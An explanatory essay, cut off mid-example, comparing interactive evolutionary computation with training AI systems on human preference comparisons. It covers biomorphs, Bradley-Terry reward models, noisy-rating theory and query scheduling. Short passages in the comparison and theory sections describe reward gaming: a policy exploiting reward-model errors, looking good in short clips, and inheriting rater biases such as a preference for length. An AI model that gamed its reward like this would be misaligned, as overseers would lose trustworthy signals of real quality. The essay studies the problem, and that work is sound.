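# Interactive evolutionary computation as a model for asking people to rate an AI system during training

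## How human ratings steer an evolutionary search and an AI system's training

Interactive evolutionary computation, which dates back to the 1980s, is a way of searching for things that people can recognise but cannot easily specify, such as an attractive image or a comfortable hearing-aid setting. A computer produces a batch of candidates, a person judges them, and the computer breeds the next batch from the ones the person preferred. Developers of AI systems now ask people for similar judgements. A person compares two things the system has just done and chooses the better one, and training then moves the system towards that choice. When the system is a language model, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

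In both interactive evolution and AI training with human ratings, people answer questions about something that is still changing, and their early answers help determine what they see later. Researchers in interactive evolution have spent decades studying how to ask such questions without tiring people. Whether their solutions would also work for training AI systems depends on how similar the two procedures are.

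### Breeding by eye

Evolutionary computation loosely imitates natural evolution. A search starts with a population of candidates, each built from a list of numbers or instructions called its genes. A program computes a fitness score for each candidate, selects those with high fitness as parents, and discards the rest. To create variation, it copies the parents' genes with small random changes and often mixes the genes of two parents. The offspring form the next generation, and the process repeats. As *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) points out, the search can handle irregular and discontinuous problems on which classical methods fail, because it needs only scores.

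For some goals, nobody can write a program to score the candidates. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, defines the term as an evolutionary search in which a human user replaces the fitness function. (It also gives a broader definition, which covers any evolutionary search with an interactive interface, but uses the narrow one.) The rest of the search is unchanged, and the user does not need to know what the genes are or how the breeding works.

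Takagi traced the field to biomorphs, figures produced by a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote in 1986. The program draws a branching figure from nine genes, which set such things as the angle and depth of the branches. It then draws several children, each differing from the parent by one step in a single gene, and the user picks one to be the next parent. Dawkins had expected trees, but by choosing whichever child looked most like an insect, he got from a single dot to recognisable insect shapes in 29 generations.

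However, the person at the screen can choose only from what the program draws. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, Dawkins recalled that later raising the number of genes from nine to sixteen dramatically increased the range of figures he could breed. Some possible figures also appear far more often than others. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* showed in simulations that random mutation of biomorphs strongly favours simple shapes, and that a moderately fit shape that appears often can win out over a fitter one that appears rarely. Those simulations used natural selection with no human chooser, but a user who sees a few children at a time may likewise never see the best figure.

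A later program, SBART, shows the user 20 images at a time. Each image is generated by an equation that turns the coordinates of every pixel into a hue, a lightness and a saturation. The user selects the images they prefer, and the program breeds 20 new equations from the ones that produced them. This repeats until the user is happy with an image.

In SBART and the biomorph program, people only pick favourites, while in other systems they score every candidate. Takagi treated picking as the smallest possible rating scale, with two levels, "selected" and "not selected". Pei and Takagi's *Research progress survey on interactive evolutionary computation* (2018) gave five or seven levels as typical for scoring. Twenty yes-or-no choices give the computer at most 20 bits of information, while twenty scores on a five-level scale give it at most about 46. Scoring also takes more effort, because the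 user has to consider how good the mediocre images are.

Scores are also relative. A user who gives an image five out of five in the second generation might give it two beside its descendants in the twelfth. Pei and Takagi argued that this is useful because, on an absolute scale, early candidates would all score low and late ones would all score high, leaving the search with smaller differences to select on. However, scores from different generations do not share a unit, so researchers cannot simply pool them.

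How much can one person give? Takagi put the usual maximum for a session at 10 or 20 generations, because of fatigue. With SBART's 20 images a round, that comes to:

- 20 images × 10 generations = 200 judgements;
- 20 images × 20 generations = 400 judgements.

400 evaluations would be very few for a search whose score takes little computation. Each round also has few candidates, because images have to fit on the screen together and users have to remember sounds or films to compare them. A search can still work with 200 to 400 judgements because any two outputs that the user cannot tell apart count as equally good. Takagi therefore describes the target as an area, rather than the single point that an ordinary optimiser would have to find.

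Takagi also described an experiment in which subjects adjusted three lights to give a computer-generated figure a particular look, either by hand or by interactive evolution. Interactive evolution did not significantly help experienced designers, but it did help people with little or no experience. They could tell good lighting from bad without knowing how to produce it. The case for training AI systems on human preferences likewise rests on people being able to judge results they couldn't produce themselves.

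### Training on comparisons

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Training adjusts its policy (the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses what to do) so that it collects more reward. A programmer normally has to write the reward, which is hard for a task such as cleaning a table. Asking a person to supply every reward instead would be impractical, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

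In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues got round this by training a second network to imitate the person's judgements.

1. The policy acts in its environment, for example by moving a simulated robot, and leaves a record of what it did.
2. The program cuts pairs of short clips, one to two seconds long, from the record and sends them to a rater. The rater marks one clip as better, marks the two as equal, or reports that they cannot compare them (in which case the program discards the pair).
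3. A reward model, the second network, learns to predict these answers. It gives a number to each moment of behaviour, and the numbers over a whole clip add up to the clip's total.
4. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can. The changed policy produces new behaviour, and new clips.

The steps run side by side, so the policy goes on learning while the rater is still answering.

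The third step needs a rule that connects totals to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives the two clips the totals R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the rater prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Suppose the totals are 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted probability that the rater picks clip 1 is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual answer. It is 0.31 if the rater picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the rater picks clip 2. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce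 the sum of these penalties over the comparisons in the data. This produces a numerical scale from the raters' choices, without any rater having to give a number.

The formula leaves raters almost no chance of error on easy questions. When the totals differ by 5, it gives the expected answer a 99.3% probability. But people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This lowers 73% to 71% and 99.3% to 94%. As a result, a single mistake on an easy pair no longer forces a large change in the model.

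With 700 human comparisons per task, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per answer, so the human work took between 30 minutes and five hours. In under an hour, the researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed. Language model developers later applied the same method to written answers instead of clips.

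### The two loops side by side

| | Interactive evolution | Preference-based training |
|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | Whole candidates, next to the rest of their generation | Pairs of short clips, or pairs of answers |
| What a judgement changes | Which candidates have offspring | The reward model, and through it the rewards for all later behaviour |
| How long it keeps its effect | One round directly, afterwards only through the offspring | As long as the comparison stays in the training data |
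| Who judges | Usually the user who wants the result | Often someone hired, who works from a description |
| How many judgements | About 200 to 400 in a session | 700 to 5,500 per task in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues |

Takagi separated two ways of putting human judgement into an optimiser. An analytical approach builds a model of the person's taste and then optimises against that model, while a synthetic approach keeps the person in the loop as a black box. He classed interactive evolution as synthetic and remarked that a perfect model of someone's preferences is difficult to build. By that division, preference-based training is analytical. The boundary was never strict, since Takagi counted 16 papers on predicting users' ratings in his own survey, most of them from the late 1990s. Still, such a predictor is optional in interactive evolution, whereas in preference-based training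 the policy learns only from the predictor.

A rater's mistake has different effects in the two systems. A user of SBART who selects the wrong image will see its offspring in the next round and can ignore them, so the mistake mostly wastes time, although a good line of images may have died out in the meantime. In preference-based training, a wrong comparison goes into a data set, and the reward model may extend its effect to behaviour that no person ever looks at. Raters in the 2017 experiments gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. But one comparison among thousands has little weight, and errors that point in different directions (noise) tend to cancel out in the fit. An error that many raters share (bias) stays in the model, and the policy earns reward every time it exploits that error.

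Comparisons can drop out of use during a training run. In the Atari experiments, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new answers about new behaviour would have enough influence. Older judgements lost influence as a result, though far more slowly than in an evolutionary search that uses each rating once.

The user of an interactive evolutionary system is the final authority on the result. If they like the image, the search has succeeded. In the 2017 study, contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs. They were raters, while the researchers were the overseer, the person or body whose wishes the training is meant to follow. The contractors' choices therefore depended on how the researchers put their wishes into writing and how the contractors interpreted those instructions.

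Human ratings that differ from the score the designers had in mind can help training as well as harm it. On the simulated four-legged "Ant", the researchers asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and the policy did significantly better than with artificial answers computed from the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, which also sped up learning. On Qbert, a game of hopping between blocks, the policy never learned to beat the first level from human answers, possibly because one- to two-second clips are confusing.

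### From bred robots to reward models

The two loops are alike partly because they are historically related. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) describes a method for small swarm robots, where nobody can easily demonstrate the right behaviour or write a reward for one robot. The robot demonstrates a policy, and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. A simple model learns from the rankings to estimate how much the expert would value a policy. The robot then searches for a better policy with an evolution strategy, a type of evolutionary search that mutates lists of numbers. It scores the offspring by the learned estimate plus a bonus for being different from earlier demonstrations.

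This method puts a reward model inside an evolutionary loop. One experiment compared it with interactive evolution, in which the rater's preferences steer the search directly. A simulated robot had to cross a maze, and a simulated expert preferred whichever policy got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average with the reward model, compared with 140 without it. Fewer demonstrations were needed because the search tried out seven offspring in each of ten rounds between questions, or 70 policies, and showed the expert only the most promising. This worked when the reward model learned from the robot's behaviour (how long it spent in each kind of situation), but a model based on the weights of the robot's neural network brought no gain over asking the expert directly. The expert's answers were also perfectly consistent, so the 3.5-fold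 reduction is weak evidence of what would happen with people who tire or waver.

A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) changed how the robot chooses its next demonstration, so that each answer would be as useful as possible for finding a good policy. On two standard test problems, again with simulated experts, about 15 rankings were enough to match a method that starts from an expert's own demonstration. The paper also tested CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy that samples candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes it according to which candidates rank highest. Without a model of the expert, CMA-ES did not reach the same performance on either problem within the number of demonstrations allowed.

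Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as the 2012 paper and its 2014 successor. They made two large changes. They showed raters short clips instead of whole runs, which cut the human time per answer by about a factor of ten, and they improved the policy with standard reinforcement learning methods instead of breeding. They kept the learned estimate of the rater's preferences when they moved to large neural networks.

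The other link is looser, because Christiano and colleagues cited interactive evolution as related work but do not report taking any technique from it. The works they cited on optimisation from human preferences outside reinforcement learning included Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures together, and a project that bred behaviours for the video-game character Super Mario. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also cites the Mario project. Sebag (2015), one of the robot researchers, drew a broader lineage in *Programmation*, a set of lecture slides. She traced her own work back to a 1996 experiment in which Michael Herdy optimised the taste of coffee by evolving blends from people's subjective choices.

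More recently, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) brought the two lines of work together again in *Improving through Interaction*. They had people rank robot movements and gestures, and used each ranking both to steer CMA-ES and to update an explicit estimate of what the user likes. Their formula for the ranking extends the Bradley-Terry rule from two options to several. In robotics, at least, people working on the problem now treat the two methods as tools they can combine.

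### What might carry over

Three features of interactive evolution seem most likely to help people who train AI systems. One is the query schedule, meaning how many questions people answer and when. A session of interactive evolution spaces its questions evenly, with one batch per generation, and ends when the user is satisfied or tired. Christiano and colleagues instead asked more questions early in training and fewer later. Timing had visible effects even in their small study, where they attributed one simulated robot's irregular progress to a contractor who departed from the usual schedule.

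Variety also matters. If all the candidates look alike, the rater has nothing to choose between, and Dennler and colleagues point out that rankings of similar candidates are noisier. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts something similar. If the totals of two clips differ by only 0.1, the better one wins just 52.5% of the time. But the most informative question may not be the most sensible one to ask a person. Dennler and colleagues show that a robot that chooses its questions purely for information ends up showing the user mediocre behaviour as its estimate improves, so the user sees no progress. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs for which several reward models gave conflicting predictions, and on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random.

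Takagi cited simulations, based on measured fluctuations in people's judgements, in which noisy ratings hardly affected evolutionary search. Pei and Takagi were more cautious, noting that some algorithms are sensitive to noise and need a filter. Noise may also depend on the questions people are asked. In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues simulated users who made mistakes on close comparisons, and varied how error-prone the program assumed them to be. When the program underestimated a user's competence, it learned more slowly and kept showing poor candidates that were hard to tell apart, which led the user to make more mistakes.

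But there are also reasons to suspect that the comparison breaks down. Fatigue ends a session of interactive evolution after a few hundred judgements, but an AI developer can replace a tired contractor and carry on, so fatigue may lead to worse ratings instead of a halt. Inconsistency also takes a different form. In interactive evolution, a single user's taste drifts during a session, and the search can drift with it. A reward model that learns from many raters has to fit one scale to people who may disagree with each other and with the overseer.

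The last is gaming, in which a candidate earns good ratings without having the quality the ratings are meant to record. Gaming is hardly possible when evolving pictures, because the only aim is to please the user. But a policy trained on predicted approval can score well by looking good in a short clip, or by exploiting an error in the reward model that no rater has seen. Raters can also game the process by answering without looking, if they are paid per answer and nobody checks.

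## Theory: what selection does with noisy ratings

Even honest raters make mistakes. An evolutionary search can tolerate many of these mistakes because it uses ratings only to choose parents. A wrong rating does harm only if it changes which candidates are chosen, and this is most likely when two candidates are about equally good.

Suppose each rating is a candidate's true quality plus a random error from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If two candidates differ in quality by 0.1, the worse one gets the higher rating 47% of the time, but choosing it loses only 0.1 in quality. If they differ by 3, the worse one gets the higher rating only 1.7% of the time. The average loss per choice is about 0.05 in both cases, but it is larger for differences in between. At a difference of 1, the worse candidate gets the higher rating 24% of the time, so the average loss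 is 0.24.

### Picking the best of 20

Suppose a search produces 20 candidates, a person rates each one once, and only the top-rated candidate becomes a parent. Quality also varies normally among the candidates, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the errors are as large as the real differences. In *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, Miller and Goldberg used a similar model to predict how much noise weakens selection. Their predictions were accurate on a simple test problem, in which fitness is the number of ones in a string of bits.

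1. Without errors, the top-rated candidate is always the best one. The highest of 20 draws from this distribution is 1.87 on average, so that is the winner's expected quality.
2. With errors, the ratings spread out more than the qualities do. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the ratings have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 20 ratings is therefore 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64 on average.
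3. Quality accounts for half of the variance in the ratings. On average, then, half of a candidate's rating is quality and the other half is luck. The winner's expected quality is 2.64 / 2 = 1.32.

The search still makes 71% of the progress it would make with perfect ratings. More generally, if the search picks the best of n candidates after m independent ratings of each, and the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the winner's expected quality is

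eₙ / √(1 + σ²/m),

where eₙ is the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution.

### More ratings or more candidates

Extra ratings can reduce the effect of noise in two ways. Explicit averaging means rating the same candidate several times and using the mean, while implicit averaging means rating more candidates once each. *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* (Halim, Singh and Ray, 2026) illustrates the extremes with a budget of 1,024 evaluations per round, which a search could use to evaluate 1,024 candidates once each or four candidates 256 times each.

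With 80 ratings, the example gives:

- Four ratings on each of 20 candidates cut the error variance from 1 to 1/4. The averaged ratings have a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.118, and the winner's expected quality is 1.87 / 1.118 = 1.67.
- One rating on each of 80 candidates leaves the errors as they were, but the highest of 80 draws is 2.43 on average. The winner's expected quality is 2.43 / 1.41 = 1.72.

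Implicit averaging comes out slightly ahead here, but the same formula gives different answers for other splits and other amounts of noise.

| How the 80 ratings are spent | Error SD 0.5 | Error SD 1 | Error SD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 candidates, 1 rating each | 2.17 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| 40 candidates, 2 ratings each | 2.04 | 1.76 | 1.25 |
| 20 candidates, 4 ratings each | 1.81 | 1.67 | 1.32 |
| 10 candidates, 8 ratings each | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.26 |

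When raters are fairly reliable, it is better to rate more candidates than to rate each one more times. When errors are twice as large as the real differences, four ratings per candidate work best. In an early study of this trade-off, *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988) showed that making each evaluation less accurate can make a search more efficient, and supported this with a case study on aligning digital images.

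Implicit averaging also helps over many generations, because a population keeps returning to the same or similar candidates and the errors in their ratings partly cancel out. *Noisy fitness evaluation in genetic algorithms and the dynamics of learning* showed that a larger population can remove the effect of noise on large problems when selection is weak. According to *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024), simple algorithms with one parent and one offspring can usually withstand no more than about one noisy evaluation every n/log n rounds, where n is the number of bits that describe a candidate. The paper proved that moderately larger populations withstand far more noise without a longer running time. *The Benefit of Sex in Noisy Evolutionary Search* (2015) found that an algorithm that recombines genes coped well with increasing noise on a simple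 test problem, while one that only mutates them failed when the noise was too strong.

Repeating ratings, by contrast, can slow the search. Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails*, proved that on one noisy test problem, evaluating each candidate more times first reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial, then makes it exponential again. They also found problems on which no fixed number of repetitions works but a larger population does.

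However, the case for implicit averaging rests partly on test problems that favor it. Halim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ahrari and colleagues, which found that its advantage depends on properties such as a steep fitness function, symmetry around the best solution, and equal noise everywhere. Equal noise is a doubtful assumption for human raters, who may disagree more about a strange picture than a plain one.

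Noise that differs between candidates can change what the search optimises. In *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, Goschin, Littman and Ackley proved that, in an idealised infinite population, choosing parents in proportion to their scores maximises expected fitness, whereas keeping a fixed top fraction maximises order statistics, which describe the high end of a candidate's scores. Suppose that half of a large population always gets 3 out of 5, and that each candidate in the other half gets 5 from 40% of raters and 1 from the rest. The steady candidates average 3 and the divisive ones 2.6, but if each candidate gets one rating and the search keeps the top fifth, only divisive candidates survive.

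A search can also use the ratings so far to decide which candidates to rate again. *On Selecting the Best Individual in Noisy Environments* (Jaśkowski and Kotłowski, 2008) compared such methods in simulations with the same normal model as above. One method rates every candidate a few times, discards the worse half, and repeats this with the rest. With 80 ratings and 20 candidates, it would use the first 40 ratings on all the candidates and the next 20 on the best ten. This worked better than giving every candidate the same number of ratings, which did poorly even with moderate noise. The method of Halim and colleagues gives more ratings to candidates whose scores vary more, and stops when it can rank the candidates with a chosen level of confidence. It outperformed leading alternatives on test problems with equal and unequal noise.

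### Errors that raters share

So far, every rating has had its own error. Suppose instead that all raters make the same error about a given candidate, for example because they all overrate a confident but wrong answer. This shared error has a standard deviation of 1, as before. Averaging ratings no longer reduces the error, so with four ratings per candidate the winner's expected quality stays at 1.32 instead of rising to 1.67, and it would still be 1.32 with four hundred.

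Real ratings probably contain both kinds of error. If each rating has an independent error on top of the shared one, again with a standard deviation of 1, the top-rated of 20 has an expected quality of 1.08 after one rating each and 1.24 after four. More raters can bring the expected quality closer to 1.32 but cannot raise it above that.

Rating 80 candidates once each would still give 1.72 in this example, because every new candidate brings a new shared error. This holds only if the errors on different candidates are unrelated. They are often related, because bias often depends on features that offspring inherit, such as the length of an answer.

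Suppose each generation consists of 20 offspring of the previous winner, whose qualities vary around the parent's with a standard deviation of 1. If rating errors are independent and vary as much as quality does, quality rises by 1.32 per generation and reaches 13.2 after ten. The latest winner's rating is also 1.32 too high, but its offspring do not inherit that error. If the error instead comes from an inherited feature that varies just as much, quality still reaches 13.2, but the bias also builds up to 13.2. The candidate is then rated 26.4, and asking more raters would confirm that rating. This calculation assumes the feature is harmless. If a large amount of it makes candidates worse, as extreme length would, true quality ends up lower.

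Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, also distinguished noisy fitness functions from approximated ones. A reward model is an approximated fitness function. It gives the same clip the same score every time, so averaging repeated scores does not reduce its errors.

### Why the winner's rating is too high

Even when rating errors are independent and average zero over all candidates, the winner's error tends to be positive, because a candidate rated too high is more likely to win. In the example, the top-rated of 20 candidates had an average rating of 2.64 and an average quality of 1.32, so its rating was too high by 1.32 on average. This error grows as the search considers more candidates.

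| Candidates, rated once each | Winner's average rating | Winner's average quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 80 | 3.43 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

A reward model can rate a million candidates, which no person could. In this theoretical model, searching through more candidates keeps improving true quality, although the score rises twice as fast as quality. Over-optimisation, where quality stops rising or starts to fall, requires a further condition, such as errors that take more extreme values than the qualities do.

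If errors are independent, a simple correction is to pull each candidate's average towards the population mean, and to pull harder when the candidate has had few ratings. Jaśkowski and Kotłowski included this method in their comparison. In the example, it amounts to giving each candidate one extra rating of 0, which lowers the winner's average from 2.64 to 1.32, its expected quality. To use the method, people need to know how large the errors are compared with the real differences between candidates, and Jaśkowski and Kotłowski note that they rarely do. Asking for fresh ratings of the winner avoids this problem, because independent new ratings would average 1.32. But if the raters share the error, the fresh ratings will average 2.64 again.

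### What happens to a mistaken rating

In a plain evolutionary search such as SBART, a mistaken rating distorts one round of selection and somewhat lowers the quality of the descendants, which the user then rates.

Some algorithms store the parent's score and compare each new offspring with it, so one lucky score could block better candidates for many rounds. Most theoretical work has therefore assumed that the search evaluates the parent again before every comparison. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, found that re-evaluating the parent can do much more harm than keeping a mistaken score.

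One theoretical analysis covers a search with one parent and one offspring per round. The search tries to turn a string of n bits into all ones, and a string's score is the number of ones before its first zero. In one noise model, the search sometimes receives the score of a copy with one random bit flipped. If the search re-evaluates the parent every round, it finishes in polynomial time only if such errors affect at most about (log n)/n² of evaluations, or roughly one in 2,000 for 100 bits. If it keeps the parent's stored score instead, it can tolerate errors in a constant share of evaluations, however long the string. For one kind of mutation, even a 50% error rate raises the upper bound on the expected running time only from n² to about 6n² rounds.

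An error in the parent's stored score does little harm because, if the score is one point too high, mutation will eventually produce an offspring whose true score is that high. If the search instead re-evaluates the parent every round, noise can make a good parent look bad in any round, and a worse offspring may then replace it.

Preference-based training also keeps raters' mistakes in its data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024), for example, analyses an algorithm that keeps every answer and uses all of them each time it estimates the reward. A single random mistake has less influence as the data grow. If raters prefer clip 1 to clip 2 in 7 out of 10 comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model estimates the difference in reward between the clips as ln(7/3), or 0.85. Changing one answer to make it 8 out of 10 raises the estimate to 1.39. With 70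 out of 100, changing one answer raises it only to 0.90.

Collecting more ratings does not correct a mistake that all raters share. Suppose two answers are equally good, but every rater gives the longer one a bonus of 1. They will choose it 73% of the time, and with enough comparisons the reward model will learn that bonus accurately. It may then apply the bonus to every long answer the policy writes.

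Preference-based training also lacks the safeguard that Antipov and Doerr found. In their search, every offspring gets a fresh evaluation, so a new candidate usually has to be good to score well. In preference-based training, the same reward model scores new behaviour, with the same errors. Only new comparisons of that behaviour, by raters who do not share those errors, can correct them.

### How many comparisons are needed

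Telling two candidates apart can take many comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the candidates differ by a small gap Δ, a rater picks the better one with probability of about 1/2 + Δ/4. After N comparisons, the better candidate has on average NΔ/4 more wins than an even split would give it, while chance moves the count by about √N/2. The expected lead is twice the chance variation when N = 16/Δ². A gap of 0.1 therefore takes about 1,600 comparisons, and a gap of 0.01 takes 160,000. A search can avoid most of these comparisons if it treats near-equal candidates as equally good, as interactive evolution does.

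*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) derives limits for a search over n adjustable settings that learns only which of two candidates is probably better, as when fitting a hearing aid by asking "better or worse?". If comparisons get harder as candidates get closer in quality, as they would with normally distributed errors, no method can guarantee a shortfall from the best solution smaller than about √(n/T) after T comparisons, up to a constant factor. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons. Numerical scores with random errors lead to the same √(1/T) rate, so asking for comparisons instead of scores does not worsen the rate.

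Their algorithm achieves this rate, but going from 10 settings to 20 multiplies the number of comparisons it needs by eight, whereas the lower limit only doubles. Both results assume one fixed function with a single best point, and that quality falls away from that point at least as steeply as on a smooth, upside-down bowl. They also assume that each answer is more likely to be right than wrong, and the proof of the lower limit treats errors as independent.

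An algorithm can also use fewer queries by querying the rater only when its estimate is uncertain. The algorithm that Ji and colleagues analysed estimates the reward from all answers so far, proposes a pair of responses, and queries the rater only if the uncertainty about that pair exceeds a threshold. The number of queries grows at most as d²/Δ², up to logarithmic factors, however many rounds the training lasts, where d is the number of features that determine the reward and Δ is the smallest difference in reward between a best response and any worse one. The proof assumes that the reward is a fixed weighted sum of known features, and that Δ is positive and given to the algorithm.

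Ji and colleagues also tested a practical version on a language model. It used 32,000 preference labels instead of 62,000 and averaged slightly higher on six benchmarks (59.0 against 58.7), although it did worse on three of them. The proof does not cover this version, which fills in the missing answers with the model's own predictions.

In *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun (2023) measured uncertainty by randomly sampling reward models that fit the answers so far, and asked the rater about a pair only when the models' predictions for it differed enough. They proved a near-optimal trade-off between the number of queries and the quality lost during learning, under assumptions that again include a fixed reward. Their analysis also supports comparing the latest policy with an older one, because two samples from the same policy tend to become too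 similar during training for a comparison to be very informative.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied when to query raters. Their algorithm collects pairs of behaviours, without asking anyone to compare them, until the pairs could increase its information about the reward by a fixed factor. It then uses experimental design, a statistical method for choosing informative measurements, to select a batch of questions that many raters can answer at the same time. Over T rounds, the number of batches grows only in proportion to log T. The batches resemble the rounds of interactive evolution, except that their size depends on what the algorithm still has to learn.

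The batches reduce waiting but do not guarantee fewer questions. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, the number of queries must grow in proportion to T to keep the total loss of quality growing only as √T. This is compatible with the fixed limit of Ji and colleagues, who ruled out the worst case by assuming a minimum gap. Choosing questions by experimental design saved many queries in a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, but the answers came from a program that consistently applied the true reward.

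An interactive session of 400 judgements, all on one pair, could reliably detect a gap of about 0.2 by the calculation above, but only if the user's taste stayed the same throughout. If it shifts halfway, the early answers reflect a preference the user no longer has. Errors that all raters share are worse, because extra comparisons make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Suppose one answer is better by 0.1, but all raters give the other a bonus of 0.2 for its length. After 1,600 comparisons, the worse answer has about a 98% chance of being ahead.

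## Experiments with simulated raters: when to ask

In both evolutionary search and preference-based training, people can be asked only a limited number of questions over a much longer run. Early answers can guide more of the run, but they concern candidates that the search will soon replace. Late answers concern candidates close to the final result, but leave little time to act on them.

Researchers compare schedules by repeating the same search many times with the questions at different points. They mostly use simulated raters, which are programs that answer from a known score. These raters cost almost nothing to run, and the known score measures the quality of the final result exactly.

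### Consulting every few generations

In the simplest kind of interactive evolution, the user judges every candidate in every generation. Many engineering and planning problems need far fewer judgements, because a program can calculate most of what matters. A fund manager, for example, wants high returns and low risk. A program can estimate both for any portfolio, but the manager has to decide how much return to give up for less risk. An ordinary search on such a problem finds a wide range of good trade-offs, and the user chooses one at the end. In an interactive search, the user answers a few questions along the way, and the program concentrates on the trade-offs they seem to like.

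*Interactive Decomposition Multi-Objective Optimization via Progressively Learned Value Functions* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a search of this kind. It keeps a set of reference points, each standing for one trade-off between the objectives, and looks for a good solution for each point.

1. The search runs for 25 generations without asking anyone, with its reference points spread evenly.
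2. The person scores a few solutions. With three objectives, the first consultation covers seven solutions, and each later one covers ten.
3. A small neural network learns a value function from all the scores so far. It predicts the person's score for a solution from that solution's results on each objective.
4. The value function scores the whole population. The reference points of the ten best solutions stay where they are, and the other points move halfway towards them.
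5. The search runs for another 25 generations, and the ten solutions that the value function now rates best go to the person for scoring.

On a three-objective test problem with 250 generations, this schedule allows nine consultations before the end, or 7 + 8 × 10 = 87 scores. The search itself produces about 23,000 candidates in that time. The simulated rater judged each solution by its worst objective, after giving each objective a weight. In the median run, the best solution ended up 0.010 from the rater's ideal, compared with 0.103 for the same search without any questions. (The comparison favours asking, because the search without questions was built to cover all trade-offs and not to find one.)

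Li and colleagues also tried intervals of 10 and 50 generations. Each consultation still covered ten solutions, so the 10-generation interval supplied about two and a half times as many scores as the standard one. It still did poorly on a test problem with thousands of false optima, where frequent consultations risk making the search settle too early. The 50-generation interval did poorly throughout because the value function had too few scores to learn from.

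The rater is asked nothing in the first 25 generations because people can hardly make sensible judgements about very poor solutions. Li and colleagues ran another test in which the rater's errors shrank during the search, to imitate a person who gets better at judging. They multiplied each score by a random number centred on 1, whose standard deviation started at 10% or 50% and fell steadily to zero by the last generation. Larger errors led to worse results. The interval stayed at 25 generations, so the test does not show whether it is better to wait longer before consulting a rater who is still learning.

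### Early, late or evenly spaced questions

*Impact of Number of Interactions, Different Interaction Patterns, and Human Inconsistencies* (Marquis, Gel and colleagues, 2015) tested the timing of questions more directly. Its evolutionary search showed the rater six solutions at a time and asked for the best and the worst. Each answer settles nine of the 15 pairwise comparisons, because the best solution beats the other five and the worst also loses to the remaining four.

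Marquis and colleagues varied the number of questions and whether most of them came near the start, the middle, the end, or both the start and end of the search. The test problems involved packing items into a limited space, scheduling jobs and choosing sites for facilities. One simulated rater scored a solution by the sum of its weighted objectives, and another by the worst of them. They reported "surprising robustness" to the different patterns of questions. A reasonable number of questions was enough to find very good or even nearly optimal solutions, and minor inconsistencies in the answers did little harm.

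A likely reason is that a program calculated the objectives in all these problems. The search could therefore improve its candidates between questions, and the rater only had to choose among trade-offs. The rater's preferences also stayed fixed, so an early answer was as valid as a late one. In preference-based training, by contrast, the policy's reward comes entirely from what raters have answered, and nobody corrects the reward model during a period without questions.

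In *When to Elicit Preferences in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Ungredda and Branke (2023) let the program choose when to ask. They studied problems in which testing a candidate uses a lot of the budget, and questions draw on the same budget. At each step, the program estimates how much another test and another question would each improve its final recommendation, then chooses the one with the larger estimated improvement per unit of budget.

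Suppose the program would currently recommend design X, with an expected value to the user of 0.70. It considers a question with two possible answers:

- With a probability of 60%, the answer raises the expected value of X to 0.80, and X remains the best choice.
- With a probability of 40%, the answer lowers X to 0.55 and shows that design Y is worth 0.75, so the program would switch to Y.

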